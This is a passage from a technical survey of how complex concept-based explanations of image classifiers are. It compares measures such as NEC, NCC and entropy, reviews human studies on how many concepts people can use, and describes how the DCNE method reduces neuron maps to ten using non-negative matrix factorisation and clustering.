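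NEC is an average over classes, so it can hide differences between them. In the bird model, most classes had about five non-zero weights, but a few had more. Models with the same NEC can also use very different numbers of concepts overall. LM4CV connects every concept to every class, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for all 200 species, and its accuracy drops to 3.6%. At the same NEC, a model with separate connections for each species could have up to 1,000 non-zero weights and, in principle, as many concepts.

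This dependence on the number of classes is a problem when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the model. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that this may be too few for varied classes. A photograph of a pineapple, for instance, may show a peeled fruit or a plant in a field, which share few visual features. Their model for skin lesions has seven classes and 73 concepts. An NEC of 5 would allow it at most 35, so it would have to drop more than half of its concepts, even if each diagnosis needed only a few.

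*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) still uses NEC, reporting accuracy at budgets of 5 to 100, which it describes as numbers of "active concepts". The budget limits weights, however. In their model, many concepts have a value of exactly zero for a given image, so the number that contribute to a prediction can be smaller than the budget.

### The Number of Contributing Concepts

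De Santis and colleagues propose the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which is a coverage count for individual decisions. They define the contribution of concept k to class r in image i as

u = |value of concept k in image i × weight of concept k for class r|

For each image and class, these contributions are ranked to find the smallest number of them needed to reach a share τ of their total. NCC is the average of this number over all images and classes. The experiments use τ = 0.95, which gives 4 contributions for the waxwing example.

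A class can now have many concepts as long as only a few contribute for each image. For example, a pineapple class might have four concepts for peeled fruit and four others for plants in a field. The class has eight non-zero weights, but at most four concepts contribute for each photograph if those for the other setting contribute almost nothing.

A real explanation from Srivastava and colleagues shows how far the two measures can differ. Their model, with an NEC of 5, correctly labels a photograph as a Bobolink, a North American songbird, on the basis of these contributions:

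| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Black V on the back | 4.30 |
| Black and white striped head | 1.94 |
| Black head and back | 0.27 |
| Small round body | 0.07 |
| No white stripes above the eyes | 0.01 |
| All other concepts | 0.03 |

The first two concepts supply 94% of the total, so this decision has three contributing concepts at 95% coverage and two at 80%, although the class has more than five non-zero weights.

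NCC has an averaging problem too. For each bird photograph, it averages over 200 species, but a user will normally want an explanation only of the one the model chose. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can compute NCC for the predicted class alone, which would be closer to what a user reads. The two versions could differ considerably if the evidence for the chosen class is more or less concentrated than the evidence for the others.

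### Entropy

NCC and other coverage counts depend on a threshold, and the waxwing explanation gains a concept when the threshold moves from 80% to 95%. Entropy avoids this by taking the whole distribution into account. If pᵢ is the share of concept i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The exponential of the entropy H, e^H, can be read as an effective number of concepts. It equals n when n concepts have equal shares and is close to 1 when one concept has nearly all the weight. In the waxwing example, H is 1.33 and e^H is about 3.8, less than the five concepts present because their shares are unequal.

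Entropy and coverage can disagree about which of two explanations is simpler. The table compares the waxwing example with two other invented ones.

| Shares | Non-zero count | 95% coverage | 80% coverage | e^H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| One concept with 50%, fifty with 1% each | 51 | 46 | 31 | 14.1 |
| Twenty concepts with 5% each | 20 | 19 | 16 | 20.0 |

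The second explanation is more complex than the third by every count, but simpler by entropy because one concept accounts for half of it. Which ranking is better depends on what the reader wants. Someone who needs only the main reason for a prediction will find the second explanation easier, while someone who wants most of the evidence will have to read through many minor concepts.

An effective number is also less practical than a coverage count for choosing which concepts to show a user. A coverage count of 3 identifies three particular concepts, whereas an effective number can be fractional, such as 3.8.

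### Faithfulness and complexity in one comparison

Dreyer and colleagues combined their 80% coverage count with a second measure of complexity, the variation between explanations of the same class. They first scaled the contributions for each prediction so that their absolute values added up to one. They then computed the standard deviation of each concept's contribution across all images of a class, and averaged the results over concepts and classes. They reasoned that explanations that vary less are less noisy. Such explanations may also take less effort to understand, since a user who has understood the explanation for one horse image can expect the next to be similar.

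An explanation can have low variation and still use many concepts. If a method gave each of 512 channels an equal share for every image, the variation would be zero, but it would take 410 channels to reach 80% of the total.

They also tested how faithfully each method ranks channels. In the flipping test, they set the channels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how much the model's output changed. In the insertion test, they started with all channels at zero and restored them in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change quickly in both tests. They ran each test on 100 predictions per model, in about 20 layers.

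The table shows results for a UNet, a model that outlines objects in street scenes. Higher scores are better on the two faithfulness tests, and lower scores are better on the two complexity measures.

| Method | Flipping | Insertion | Variation | Channels for 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.57 | 4.96 | 0.47 | 27.2% |
| LRP-γ | 4.90 | 5.54 | 0.66 | 22.2% |
| LRP-ε | 4.32 | 5.18 | 1.12 | 26.6% |
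| Gradient | 4.81 | 5.65 | 0.72 | 32.5% |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 | 3.72 | 0.28 | 60.5% |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 3.63 | 0.77 | 58.7% |

Ranking channels by their maximum activation gave the most consistent explanations but also the longest. At 60.5% of channels, an explanation in a 512-channel layer would include about 310, compared with about 114 for LRP-γ. The explanations are consistent because a channel tends to respond whenever its pattern is in the image, whether or not the model uses it for the object in question. For the same reason, many channels receive a moderate share. The activation methods were also the least faithful on this model, so the consistency of maximum activation is of little value.

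The three LRP methods differ in how they handle conflicting evidence. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9 to a neuron, which sum to 1. LRP-ε, the basic rule with a small stabilising term, gives the inputs about 10 and −9 times the neuron's relevance, and such large opposing values make explanations noisy. LRP-γ gives extra weight to the positive contribution, which reduces these factors to about 3.6 and −2.6 at the common setting of 0.25. LRP-z⁺ ignores negative contributions, so the factors are 1 and 0. It produces the least noisy maps of the three but discards the evidence against a class.

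Dreyer and colleagues call LRP-γ a good compromise between faithfulness and complexity in most experiments. On the UNet, it ranked first in the flipping test and second in the insertion test. It also needed the fewest channels, and its variation was moderate.

The drawback of the compromise is clearer on DeepLabV3+, another model that outlines objects. There the gradient scored 3.66 for flipping and 3.77 for insertion, well above LRP-γ's 2.78 and 2.75. But the gradient's explanations varied twice as much (0.56 against 0.28) and needed more channels (42.6% against 34.1%). On YOLOv5, which locates objects, LRP-ε was more faithful than LRP-γ and needed fewer channels (35.1% against 41.5%), although its explanations varied more.

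None of these explanations is short in absolute terms. The lowest coverage result for any method and model, 17.8% for LRP-γ on YOLOv6, would still be about 91 channels in a layer of 512, compared with the ten maps that Kondapaneni and colleagues show.

### What the counts leave out

All of these counts treat concepts as equally easy to read, but statements about what is missing from a picture are probably harder to use than statements about what is there. Srivastava and colleagues found that such negative concepts made up 23% of the top five concepts in LF-CBM's explanations of bird photographs, but only 0.6% in their own model's. Limiting the number of concepts did not remove the negative ones. With an NEC of 5, LF-CBM's explanation of one bird listed iridescent feathers and four absent features, including "NOT a brown and white color scheme" and "NOT a black and white color scheme". The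 counts also ignore the length of each description, and whether a map highlights a clear part of the bird or an indistinct area of background.

Counts also don't adjust for repetition. The ten maps of CRP-10 count as ten even though many of them show nearly the same region. Named concepts can repeat each other too. For another bird, LaBo's explanation with an NEC of 5 included both "often forming flocks with other goldfinches" and a longer version that added "and similar small birds". A reader learns little from the second, and neither describes anything visible in a portrait of one bird.

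De Santis and colleagues reduce repetition by merging concepts whose names are almost identical in meaning according to a language model. This only works if the names are precise. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and automatically named each one with a common English word. Two concepts were both named "bridges", but one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Merging them by name would reduce the number of concepts but lose a real distinction. Comparing the images that activate each concept would be a safer test, though it takes more work.

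Complexity measures that count concepts count each one equally, even though some may have no clear meaning. Rao and colleagues asked people whether the images that most strongly activated a concept had something recognisable in common. Ratings were lowest for concepts whose assigned names fitted poorly, which suggests that some of these concepts did not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

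An explanation can be very short even if its concepts are meaningless. When De Santis and colleagues gave VLG-CBM random words as concepts, it nearly matched an ordinary classifier's accuracy, with an NCC of only about 1.5. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes in advance and labels it as present only in images of those classes, so learning to predict a random word is almost the same as learning to predict the class. Accuracy dropped substantially when they labelled each concept across all images instead. A low NCC is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation unless the concepts have been checked separately.

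Finally, the counts leave out the effort of learning what the concepts mean. CRP typically shows eight reference images for each neuron, so a reader who meets ten unfamiliar neurons has 80 pictures to study besides the ten maps, and one who meets 300 has 2,400. Readers have less to learn if the same concepts recur in later explanations, but NCC does not measure how often they do. De Santis and colleagues compare their models for birds and for everyday images at an NCC of 5, although the bird model has 278 concepts in total and the everyday-image model has 2,648.

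## How many concepts can a person use?

The number of maps or concepts in an explanation matters only if people stop benefiting beyond some point. Kondapaneni and colleagues assume that such a point exists and call it the human "perception budget". They put it at about seven concepts and note that their ten maps per photograph come much closer to it than the full set of CRP maps. They scored the maps against expert masks but did not test them with people, so this part of their argument depends on older psychology research.

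That research mostly measured how well people identify or remember simple things such as tones and digits. Later experiments with explanations show that people get slower, and worse at spotting concepts, as lists grow, but the experiments do not show a sharp limit at seven, ten or any other number.

### The number seven

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) discussed two separate limits that seemed to lie near seven. The first concerns absolute judgement, which means identifying a stimulus with nothing to compare it to. In one experiment, listeners heard one tone at a time and answered with the number assigned to it. They never confused two or three different tones and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more.

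Miller expressed such results in bits. Choosing correctly among N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits, so telling four tones apart conveys 2 bits and telling eight apart conveys 3. As the number of tones increased, the information in the listeners' answers rose at first and then levelled off at about 2.5 bits. This is equivalent to about six tones, however many the experimenter plays. Other judgements had similar limits:

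| Judgement | Limit in bits | Distinct categories |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Size of a square | 2.2 | about 5 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.2 to 3.9 | 10 to 15 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | about 24 |

The average for stimuli that vary in only one respect was about 6.5 categories. Reading time didn't cause this limit, because the observers could take as long as they wanted to answer. People can tell apart many more positions of a dot in a square, which varies in two respects (last row). Miller adds that they can identify hundreds of faces and thousands of words, which vary in many respects. Attribution maps differ in the position, size and shape of their highlighted regions, so the 6.5 figure doesn't carry over to them, and a reader can presumably tell apart far more than seven.

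The second limit is on immediate memory, where people can repeat back about seven digits. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven in both limits was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". People can remember more by grouping items into chunks, familiar combinations that they treat as one item. Someone who recognises 1-9-4-5 as a year has one item to remember instead of four.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of data and lowered the estimate to three to five chunks. He regards Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. If the perception budget were a memory limit, ten maps would be at least twice Cowan's limit. But he warns that capacity limits are useful only if researchers can carefully describe the conditions under which they apply.

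### Maps that stay on the screen

People don't read explanations under those conditions. In a memory test, the digits are gone by the time the person has to repeat them. A set of heatmaps normally stays on the screen, so a reader at the tenth map can look back at the first.

Memory still matters when a reader must consider several maps together. To decide whether the evidence from a waxwing's belly and wing outweighs the evidence from the branch behind it, a reader has to keep all three meanings in mind. Cowan suggests that the focus of attention has a fixed capacity, while other forms of temporary storage are limited by time. If so, three to five may be a reasonable guess for how many maps a person can compare at once. The number they can read one after another would depend more on time and patience.

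Kondapaneni and colleagues base their argument for separate maps on Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002), who studied how people learn complex material one element at a time. That research doesn't set a maximum number of maps, since a reader who takes them one at a time could in principle get through all 300 in CRP-300.

### A test with 8, 16 and 32 concepts

A more direct way to find a limit is to give people explanations of different lengths, as Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did for image classifiers in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They describe earlier work on complexity by Lage and colleagues (2019) as limited to decision sets (collections of if-then rules). Meanwhile, methods for explaining images were using from 112 concepts, in one bird classifier, to 1,197, in *Network Dissection*.

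Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw ten photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which ones appeared in each photograph. Each concept had a positive or negative weight for each of four types of scene. The interface added up the weights of the marked concepts to give a score for each type, and the participants then chose the type they thought the classifier had predicted. Another group saw ten example photographs for each type of scene instead of concepts.

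| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a photograph that participants marked as present. It fell by about 15 percentage points as the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32, with most of the drop between 8 and 16. Memory limits seem unlikely to explain the drop, because the concepts stayed on the screen throughout.

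Haste is a more likely cause. The median time divided by the number of concepts was 2.2 seconds for the shortest list, 1.7 for the middle one and 1.4 for the longest, so participants may have become less careful as the work increased. The concepts added in the longer lists may also have been harder to see. The measure also ignores false positives, so a participant who marked every concept as present would have scored 100%.

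Participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts in the picture even when the list had only eight, so length is not the only problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts are also hard for image models to learn. They trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts and scored their performance, with higher scores being better. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts used to explain scenes and 37.5% for the scenes themselves. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. Five obscure concepts could easily be harder to use than ten obvious ones.

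### Why accuracy stayed the same

For the groups with concepts, a prediction counted as correct if the participant's marks gave the highest score to the scene type the classifier had chosen. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Marking every concept correctly would always have given the correct prediction, because the researchers used only photographs for which the explanation then agreed with the classifier. Mistakes in recognising concepts therefore made more than a third of the predictions wrong, regardless of the length of the list.

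Accuracy most likely stayed near 64% while recognition fell because the extra concepts carried little weight. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of the class "bedroom" with 37 concepts, in which a bed counts +4.2, a coffee table −1.5 and a flower −0.1. The seven largest weights make up almost half of the total absolute weight, and the 14 smallest only about 14%. Overlooking a flower would therefore rarely change which scene scores highest.

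The best result with concepts was only 4.8 percentage points higher than the result with example photographs, and the standard deviations were 24 to 30 points. If these reflect variation between participants and the groups were of equal size, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven points, so the gain could easily be chance. By the same calculation, the fall in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is a little over two standard errors, which is better evidence but still not strong.

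Eight concepts worked as well as 32 for predicting the model's output and took less than half the time. Example photographs took even less time. But someone who wants to find out whether a bird classifier relies on branches needs a list that includes branches, even if their weight is small.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that there is an upper limit of 32 concepts. They base this limit on a question about preferences. Participants saw a bar chart showing how many of the model's predictions were correctly explained with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and chose the explanation they liked best. The separate recognition task can't establish such a limit, because its longest list had 32 concepts and accuracy had not fallen at that length.

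| Concepts | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 12% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 32 | 21% |
| 64 | 6% |

The share for 4 concepts is the remainder after subtracting the other four shares from 100%. Few people wanted 64 concepts, but almost three quarters wanted 16 or fewer, so the same answers could support a limit of 16. The choice also depended on the bar chart. One participant preferred 16 because longer explanations were only slightly more correct. More people might have chosen 64 if correctness had kept rising steeply up to that point.

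A preference for short explanations is useful for a designer to know about, but it doesn't show what people can use. The experiment also doesn't transfer directly to heatmaps, because its participants had to search each photograph for a named object. Readers of a heatmap can see where to look but have to work out what the highlighted region means. Having a group read 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 heatmaps of the same photographs would test the choice of ten much better.

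### Correct concepts and trust

A newer study asked people to judge explanations with up to 70 concepts. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, examined concept bottleneck models and observed that such a model can classify birds well while using concepts that are not in the picture. Their measure, Clarity, therefore combines three quantities:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

S is sparsity, the share of available concepts that are inactive for a photograph. P is precision, the share of active concepts that are present according to human annotations. A is the accuracy of the model's class predictions. The formula is a harmonic mean, so the result is low if any one of the three is low. The table compares two of the paper's models for birds, which both choose from 312 concepts.

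| | Concepts learned from human labels | Concepts estimated by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Sparsity | 0.966 | 0.837 |
| Precision | 0.538 | 0.153 |
| Clarity | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Active concepts per photograph | about 11 | about 51 |

The second model is more accurate, but about 85% of the concepts it uses for a typical photograph are wrong. In an example from their scene models, the annotations for a photograph of chaparral, a type of shrubland, contain 13 concepts. One model selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct. Another selected 54, of which 11 were correct, so it had one more correct concept and 33 more wrong ones. The longer explanation would still score higher on any measure that counts only how many of the true concepts an explanation finds, much as extra maps help a method on the bird benchmark.

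Sparsity is a poor measure of how many concepts a person has to read, because it also depends on how many the model has available. Fifty active concepts give a sparsity of 0.84 if there are 312 in total, but 0.98 if there are 2,648, as in one of the models of De Santis and colleagues. The person still has to read 50 concepts, so Clarity penalises long explanations only weakly when many concepts are available.

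Panousis and Marcos also tested their measure with 50 people, each of whom judged 30 explanations. The explanations came from eight models and 100 bird photographs, and the researchers showed at most 70 concepts at a time to avoid overwhelming people. Participants saw each concept's contribution in green if it supported the prediction and in red if it opposed it. They rated how likely the model was to be right, from −2 (almost certainly wrong) to +2 (almost certainly right). The researchers called a model's average rating its trust score and compared it with several measures.

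| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

These correlations rest on only eight models, and the last two could be due to chance. Still, the result for precision suggests that people trust explanations whose concepts are correct. Length seems to matter less, since the correlation with trust was the same to four decimal places when Panousis and Marcos left sparsity out of the formula.

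In these models, shorter lists also tended to be more correct, so it would be premature to conclude that people don't mind long lists. When the researchers limited one model to its four strongest concepts, 80% were correct, compared with 38% when it used 64 concepts. Separating the effects of length and correctness would require lists of different lengths with the same precision.

The trust scores also don't measure whether participants understood the models well enough to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants tended to trust the more accurate models less, and although this negative correlation is uncertain, it is a reason for caution. A short list of correct concepts could make people confident in a model that is often wrong.

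### The time it takes to interpret a feature

In both of these studies, the concepts already had names. Someone looking at a neuron's heatmaps has to name the concept first, which takes much longer.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, measured how well people could interpret features from a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs. For each feature, participants studied five photographs, each divided into 16 patches that were scored by how strongly the feature responded. They wrote down what they thought the feature detected, then predicted the scores for ten new photographs. The researchers limited the scores to low, medium and high to make them easier to predict.

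The researchers also limited the survey to two features, one for tree branches and one for water, because these alone took participants 25 minutes on average. Both features were among those that responded most strongly, and both have simple names. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or too vague, such as "an object part".

The 12 minutes per feature include scoring that a normal user would not do. Participants had to give 320 scores, 16 for each of 20 photographs. If each score took three seconds, the scoring took 16 minutes, leaving nine minutes to study and describe the two features. At that rate, describing ten features would take 45 minutes and describing 300 would take more than 22 hours. The three seconds are a guess, but even if each feature took much less time, a large set of unnamed maps would be impractical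 for everyday use.

The effort of studying neurons is easier to justify when the same ones recur from one photograph to the next, as in CRP-10. An hour spent studying ten such neurons could be worthwhile for someone who will look at hundreds of photographs.

### Developers and other experts

One objection to a fixed limit is that it may not suit every reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that developers looking for faults in a model may accept more complexity in return for a more correct explanation. They expect the recognition results to hold for machine learning experts too, because seeing whether a photograph contains a lamp takes no technical knowledge, but experts' preferences may well differ.

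This seems right for lamps but less so for birds. An ornithologist will recognise a wingbar faster than a beginner, and may see a whole pattern of head stripes as one familiar unit. Miller described this kind of grouping, which would let an expert take in more features at once. Kondapaneni and colleagues argue that experts, not untrained volunteers, should assess explanations of specialised classifiers. None of the human studies described here tested ornithologists or developers, so how many more concepts they could use remains a guess.

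How many concepts a person can use also depends on their purpose. A birdwatcher who wants to know why an app chose "Cedar Waxwing" may look at the explanation for a few seconds. A developer who suspects that the app relies on branches may spend a day on it and prefer 300 maps to ten, because the ten may not include the branch. A sensible design could show a few concepts first and let the user ask for more. The right number to show first would then depend on the particular group of users, and the designer could test it with them.

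### Labels written by language models

Another reply is that a person no longer has to interpret neurons at all, because a language model can name them in advance. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, automate this with a loop:

1. The system starts with a list of ten candidate names for a neuron, taken from the classes of a large image dataset, and a score for each.
2. A language model reads the list and proposes a new name.
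3. An image generator makes five pictures of the proposed concept.
4. The vision model processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the new name's score.

The loop repeats ten times, and then the language model proposes one more general name based on the best three. The method keeps the name with the highest score. For one neuron, the process began with candidates such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the final name for 25% of neurons, and the others kept a name from the original vocabulary.

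The names usually describe something that activates the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95, meaning that a generated picture of the named concept activated the neuron more than a control picture did about 95% of the time. The best of three earlier methods reached 0.84. They also used an image editor to remove the named object from some photographs, although the edits were not always clean. Removing a volcano reduced the "volcano" neuron's activation almost to zero.

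A label can get a high AUC and still be incomplete. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, pictures of cats will activate it more than random pictures, so "cat" will score well. Correlation is a stricter test because it compares the label with the neuron's activity over a whole dataset, including the pictures of cars. LINE again ranked first overall on this measure, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. A separate vision model judged which images matched the labels, and its errors may have lowered the figure.

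Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with human judges in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They asked people which images contained the named concept, and estimated how well the concept's presence correlated with the neuron's activity over all images. Earlier studies had mostly shown people the images that activate a neuron most and asked whether the label fitted them, which cannot show whether the label also fits images that activate the neuron weakly, or whether other images of the concept leave it inactive. By choosing the most informative images and combining the answers statistically, Oikarinen and colleagues cut the estimated cost of their test from $108,000 to $720.

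Oikarinen and colleagues tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models. The best method, which chooses names from a fixed vocabulary, had an average correlation of 0.19, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Two methods based on language models averaged about 0.12, no better than the simpler alternatives. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods concentrate too much on the strongest responses and so produce names that are too specific. The judges, who weren't experts in the subjects of the images, made mistakes in about 13% of cases, which also lowers the scores.

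Automated labelling may improve with stronger language models than the one LINE used, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, a language model that read only written captions of the patches already outperformed the average participant, as measured by the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

| Feature | Language model | Average participant |
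|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The model also tended to do well where people did well, with a correlation of 0.62 across 14 of the photographs. But the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87, and the comparison covers only two easy features. When the same automated procedure labelled features from 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average score for a combination ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

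Other difficulties are specific to the domain. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that their system needs a language model that knows the relevant concepts and an image generator that can draw them, and that models may not meet these requirements for medical or satellite images. Fine differences between sparrows could cause the same problem. If the generator drew the moustache stripe in the wrong place, a correct name would get a low score.

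Even perfect labels would not settle how long an explanation should be. Readers would not have to spend minutes working out what each feature means, but they would still face a list of named concepts. Participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues were given such a list, and when it had 32 concepts, they overlooked 43% of the ones in the picture.

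## How can thousands of neuron maps be reduced to ten?

Kondapaneni and colleagues discard most of the neurons and merge the maps of the rest. Their method, Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations (DCNE), selects 300 neurons for a species. For each photograph, it then looks for ten patterns whose weighted sums approximate each of the 300 maps. The reader sees only these ten. Finally, it finds patterns that recur across photographs of the same species.

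If E is the original set of maps, E_s the short set and Q the best-match score against the expert masks, the aim is

Q(E_s) ≈ Q(E), with |E_s| ≪ |E|

The short set should be far smaller than the full set and score nearly as well. DCNE optimises for this only indirectly, by fitting the short set to reproduce the neuron maps. The masks are not used until the researchers choose a threshold and score the result. A short set could reproduce the maps well overall and still lose a thin stripe that birdwatchers rely on, so the researchers had to test whether it still scored nearly as well.

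### From 8,000 neurons to 300

DCNE starts from the neuron maps of Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). Factorising all 8,000 or so would be slow, so Kondapaneni and colleagues keep only the maps of CRP-300, the 300 neurons with the most relevance for the species. They use the same 300 neurons for every photograph, which later lets them compare photographs.

This step removes about 96% of the neurons before any are merged. It may also favour some layers over others. If every layer passes on about the same total relevance, a neuron in a layer of 64 channels has, on average, eight times the relevance of one in a layer of 512. Neurons in late layers can still rank highly if a few of them hold most of their layer's relevance. Kondapaneni and colleagues do not report which layers their 300 neurons come from.

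### From 300 maps to ten

Each CRP map is as large as the photograph, 448 by 448 pixels. DCNE writes the map out as a single row of 200,704 numbers and stacks the rows of all 300 neurons into a matrix M. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates M by the product of two smaller matrices:

M ≈ W × H, with no negative numbers in W or H

H has ten rows of 200,704 numbers. Each row is a component, a pattern spread over the pixels of the photograph. W has 300 rows of ten numbers, and each row gives the amounts of the ten components that make up one neuron's map. NMF starts from an initial guess and adjusts W and H over at most 200 rounds in this study to bring their product closer to M. DCNE then reshapes each row of H into an image to produce the ten concise maps. The factorisation takes about 45 seconds per photograph on a desktop processor, or about 45 minutes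 for the 60 photographs of a species.

Suppose a photograph has only four pixels, so its neuron maps can be factorised by hand. The wing occupies the first two pixels and the belly the last two, and four neurons have the maps in the table. Two components are enough, one for the wing (1, 1, 0, 0) and one for the belly (0, 0, 1, 1).

| Neuron | Map | Amount of wing | Amount of belly |
|---|---|---|---|
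| A | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| D | (2, 2, 3, 3) | 2 | 3 |

Neuron D's map, for example, is 2 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 3, 3). The two patterns reproduce the maps exactly because A and B have the same pattern at different strengths and D is a sum of both patterns. Real maps are less regular, so ten components can only approximate 300 of them.

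The components look like parts of a bird because NMF can only add patterns, not subtract them. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, contrast this with principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique in which positive and negative values can cancel out. For the four maps above, PCA would give components of roughly (1, 1, 0.62, 0.62) and (−0.62, −0.62, 1, 1). These also reproduce the maps perfectly, but the first blends the wing with the belly and the second subtracts the wing from the belly.

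The ban on negative numbers is a problem because CRP maps can contain negative relevance, which is evidence against the class. Kondapaneni and colleagues do not explain how they handled negative values. If they set them to zero, the ten maps show only evidence for the species.

NMF also does not always have a single best answer. Suppose there were only two neurons, with the maps (2, 2, 3, 3) and (4, 4, 3, 3). The wing and belly components would reproduce both maps exactly, but so would the two maps themselves, used as components, so quality of fit is no basis for choosing the cleaner answer. The four-neuron example avoids this ambiguity because A and C each respond to only one part. According to *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), practitioners often add a constraint to select the most meaningful solution, such as a preference for components with many zeros. Kondapaneni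 and colleagues mention no such constraint. This could be one reason some of their maps combine features that the bird guide lists separately, such as the beak and crown of the White-crowned Sparrow.

### Linking maps across photographs

NMF runs on each photograph separately, so the ten maps come in no consistent order. Comparing maps pixel by pixel would not help match them across photographs, because the birds are in different places and face different ways.

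DCNE instead describes each concise map by its resemblance to the 300 neuron maps of the same photograph. It measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

For maps without negative values, the result is 1 if the two have the same pattern, whatever their strength, and 0 if they do not overlap. In the four-pixel example, the similarities are:

| Component | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
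|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Belly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |

Suppose the bird faces the other way in a second photograph, so that the wing occupies the last two pixels. The wing component becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), which shares no pixels with the earlier one. But the neuron maps have moved with the wing, so its similarities to them are still 1, 1, 0 and 0.55, and this list identifies the wing in both photographs.

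For a real species, 60 photographs with ten concise maps each give 600 lists of 300 similarities. DCNE groups the lists with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves out isolated ones as noise. Kondapaneni and colleagues set its distance limit to 1.4 and its minimum cluster size to five. If the limit refers to ordinary straight-line distance, two maps are 1.4 apart when their similarities differ by about 0.08 for every neuron. DBSCAN does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance, but these two settings strongly influence it.

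Each cluster is supposed to represent one feature of the species, and Kondapaneni and colleagues illustrate it with the five maps closest to its centre. They are inconsistent about the number of clusters, giving at most seven per species in the method description and four to ten in an appendix, while one chart has only three for the White-crowned Sparrow.

### Why not cluster the relevances or the raw maps?

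Kondapaneni and colleagues considered two simpler ways of grouping. The first is to describe each photograph by a single list of the 300 neurons' relevances and cluster the lists. This can group whole photographs but not the wing stripes within them. The second is to cluster the raw maps, but this would group features by their position in the picture. Matching wing stripes on two birds would fall into different clusters if one bird faced left and the other right.

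Clustering relevances can also reveal the different strategies by which a model recognises a class, as Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. They fit several overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the relevances of each class and treat the centre of each one as a typical decision. For flamingos, the strategies correspond to different viewpoints and distances. The method also exposed faults in a large image dataset, such as photographs of tigers labelled "tiger cat" and dogs that the model recognised partly by their tennis balls. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* uses the same technique to flag unusual predictions. Users can learn from this technique whether a decision was typical, whereas DCNE's clusters are meant to show which parts of the bird the model uses.

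DCNE only partly solves the problem of position, because it still compares maps by the pixels they highlight. Suppose one neuron responds to yellow and another to smooth feathers, and both are relevant on a waxwing's belly. Their maps will be almost identical and NMF will merge them, so the reader sees that the belly matters but not whether its colour or its texture does. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses this problem for another method that clusters heatmaps, and recommends clustering the relevances of a deeper layer. Different channels in such a layer tend to respond to different concepts, even when the concepts overlap in the picture, as background texture and a colour cast do.

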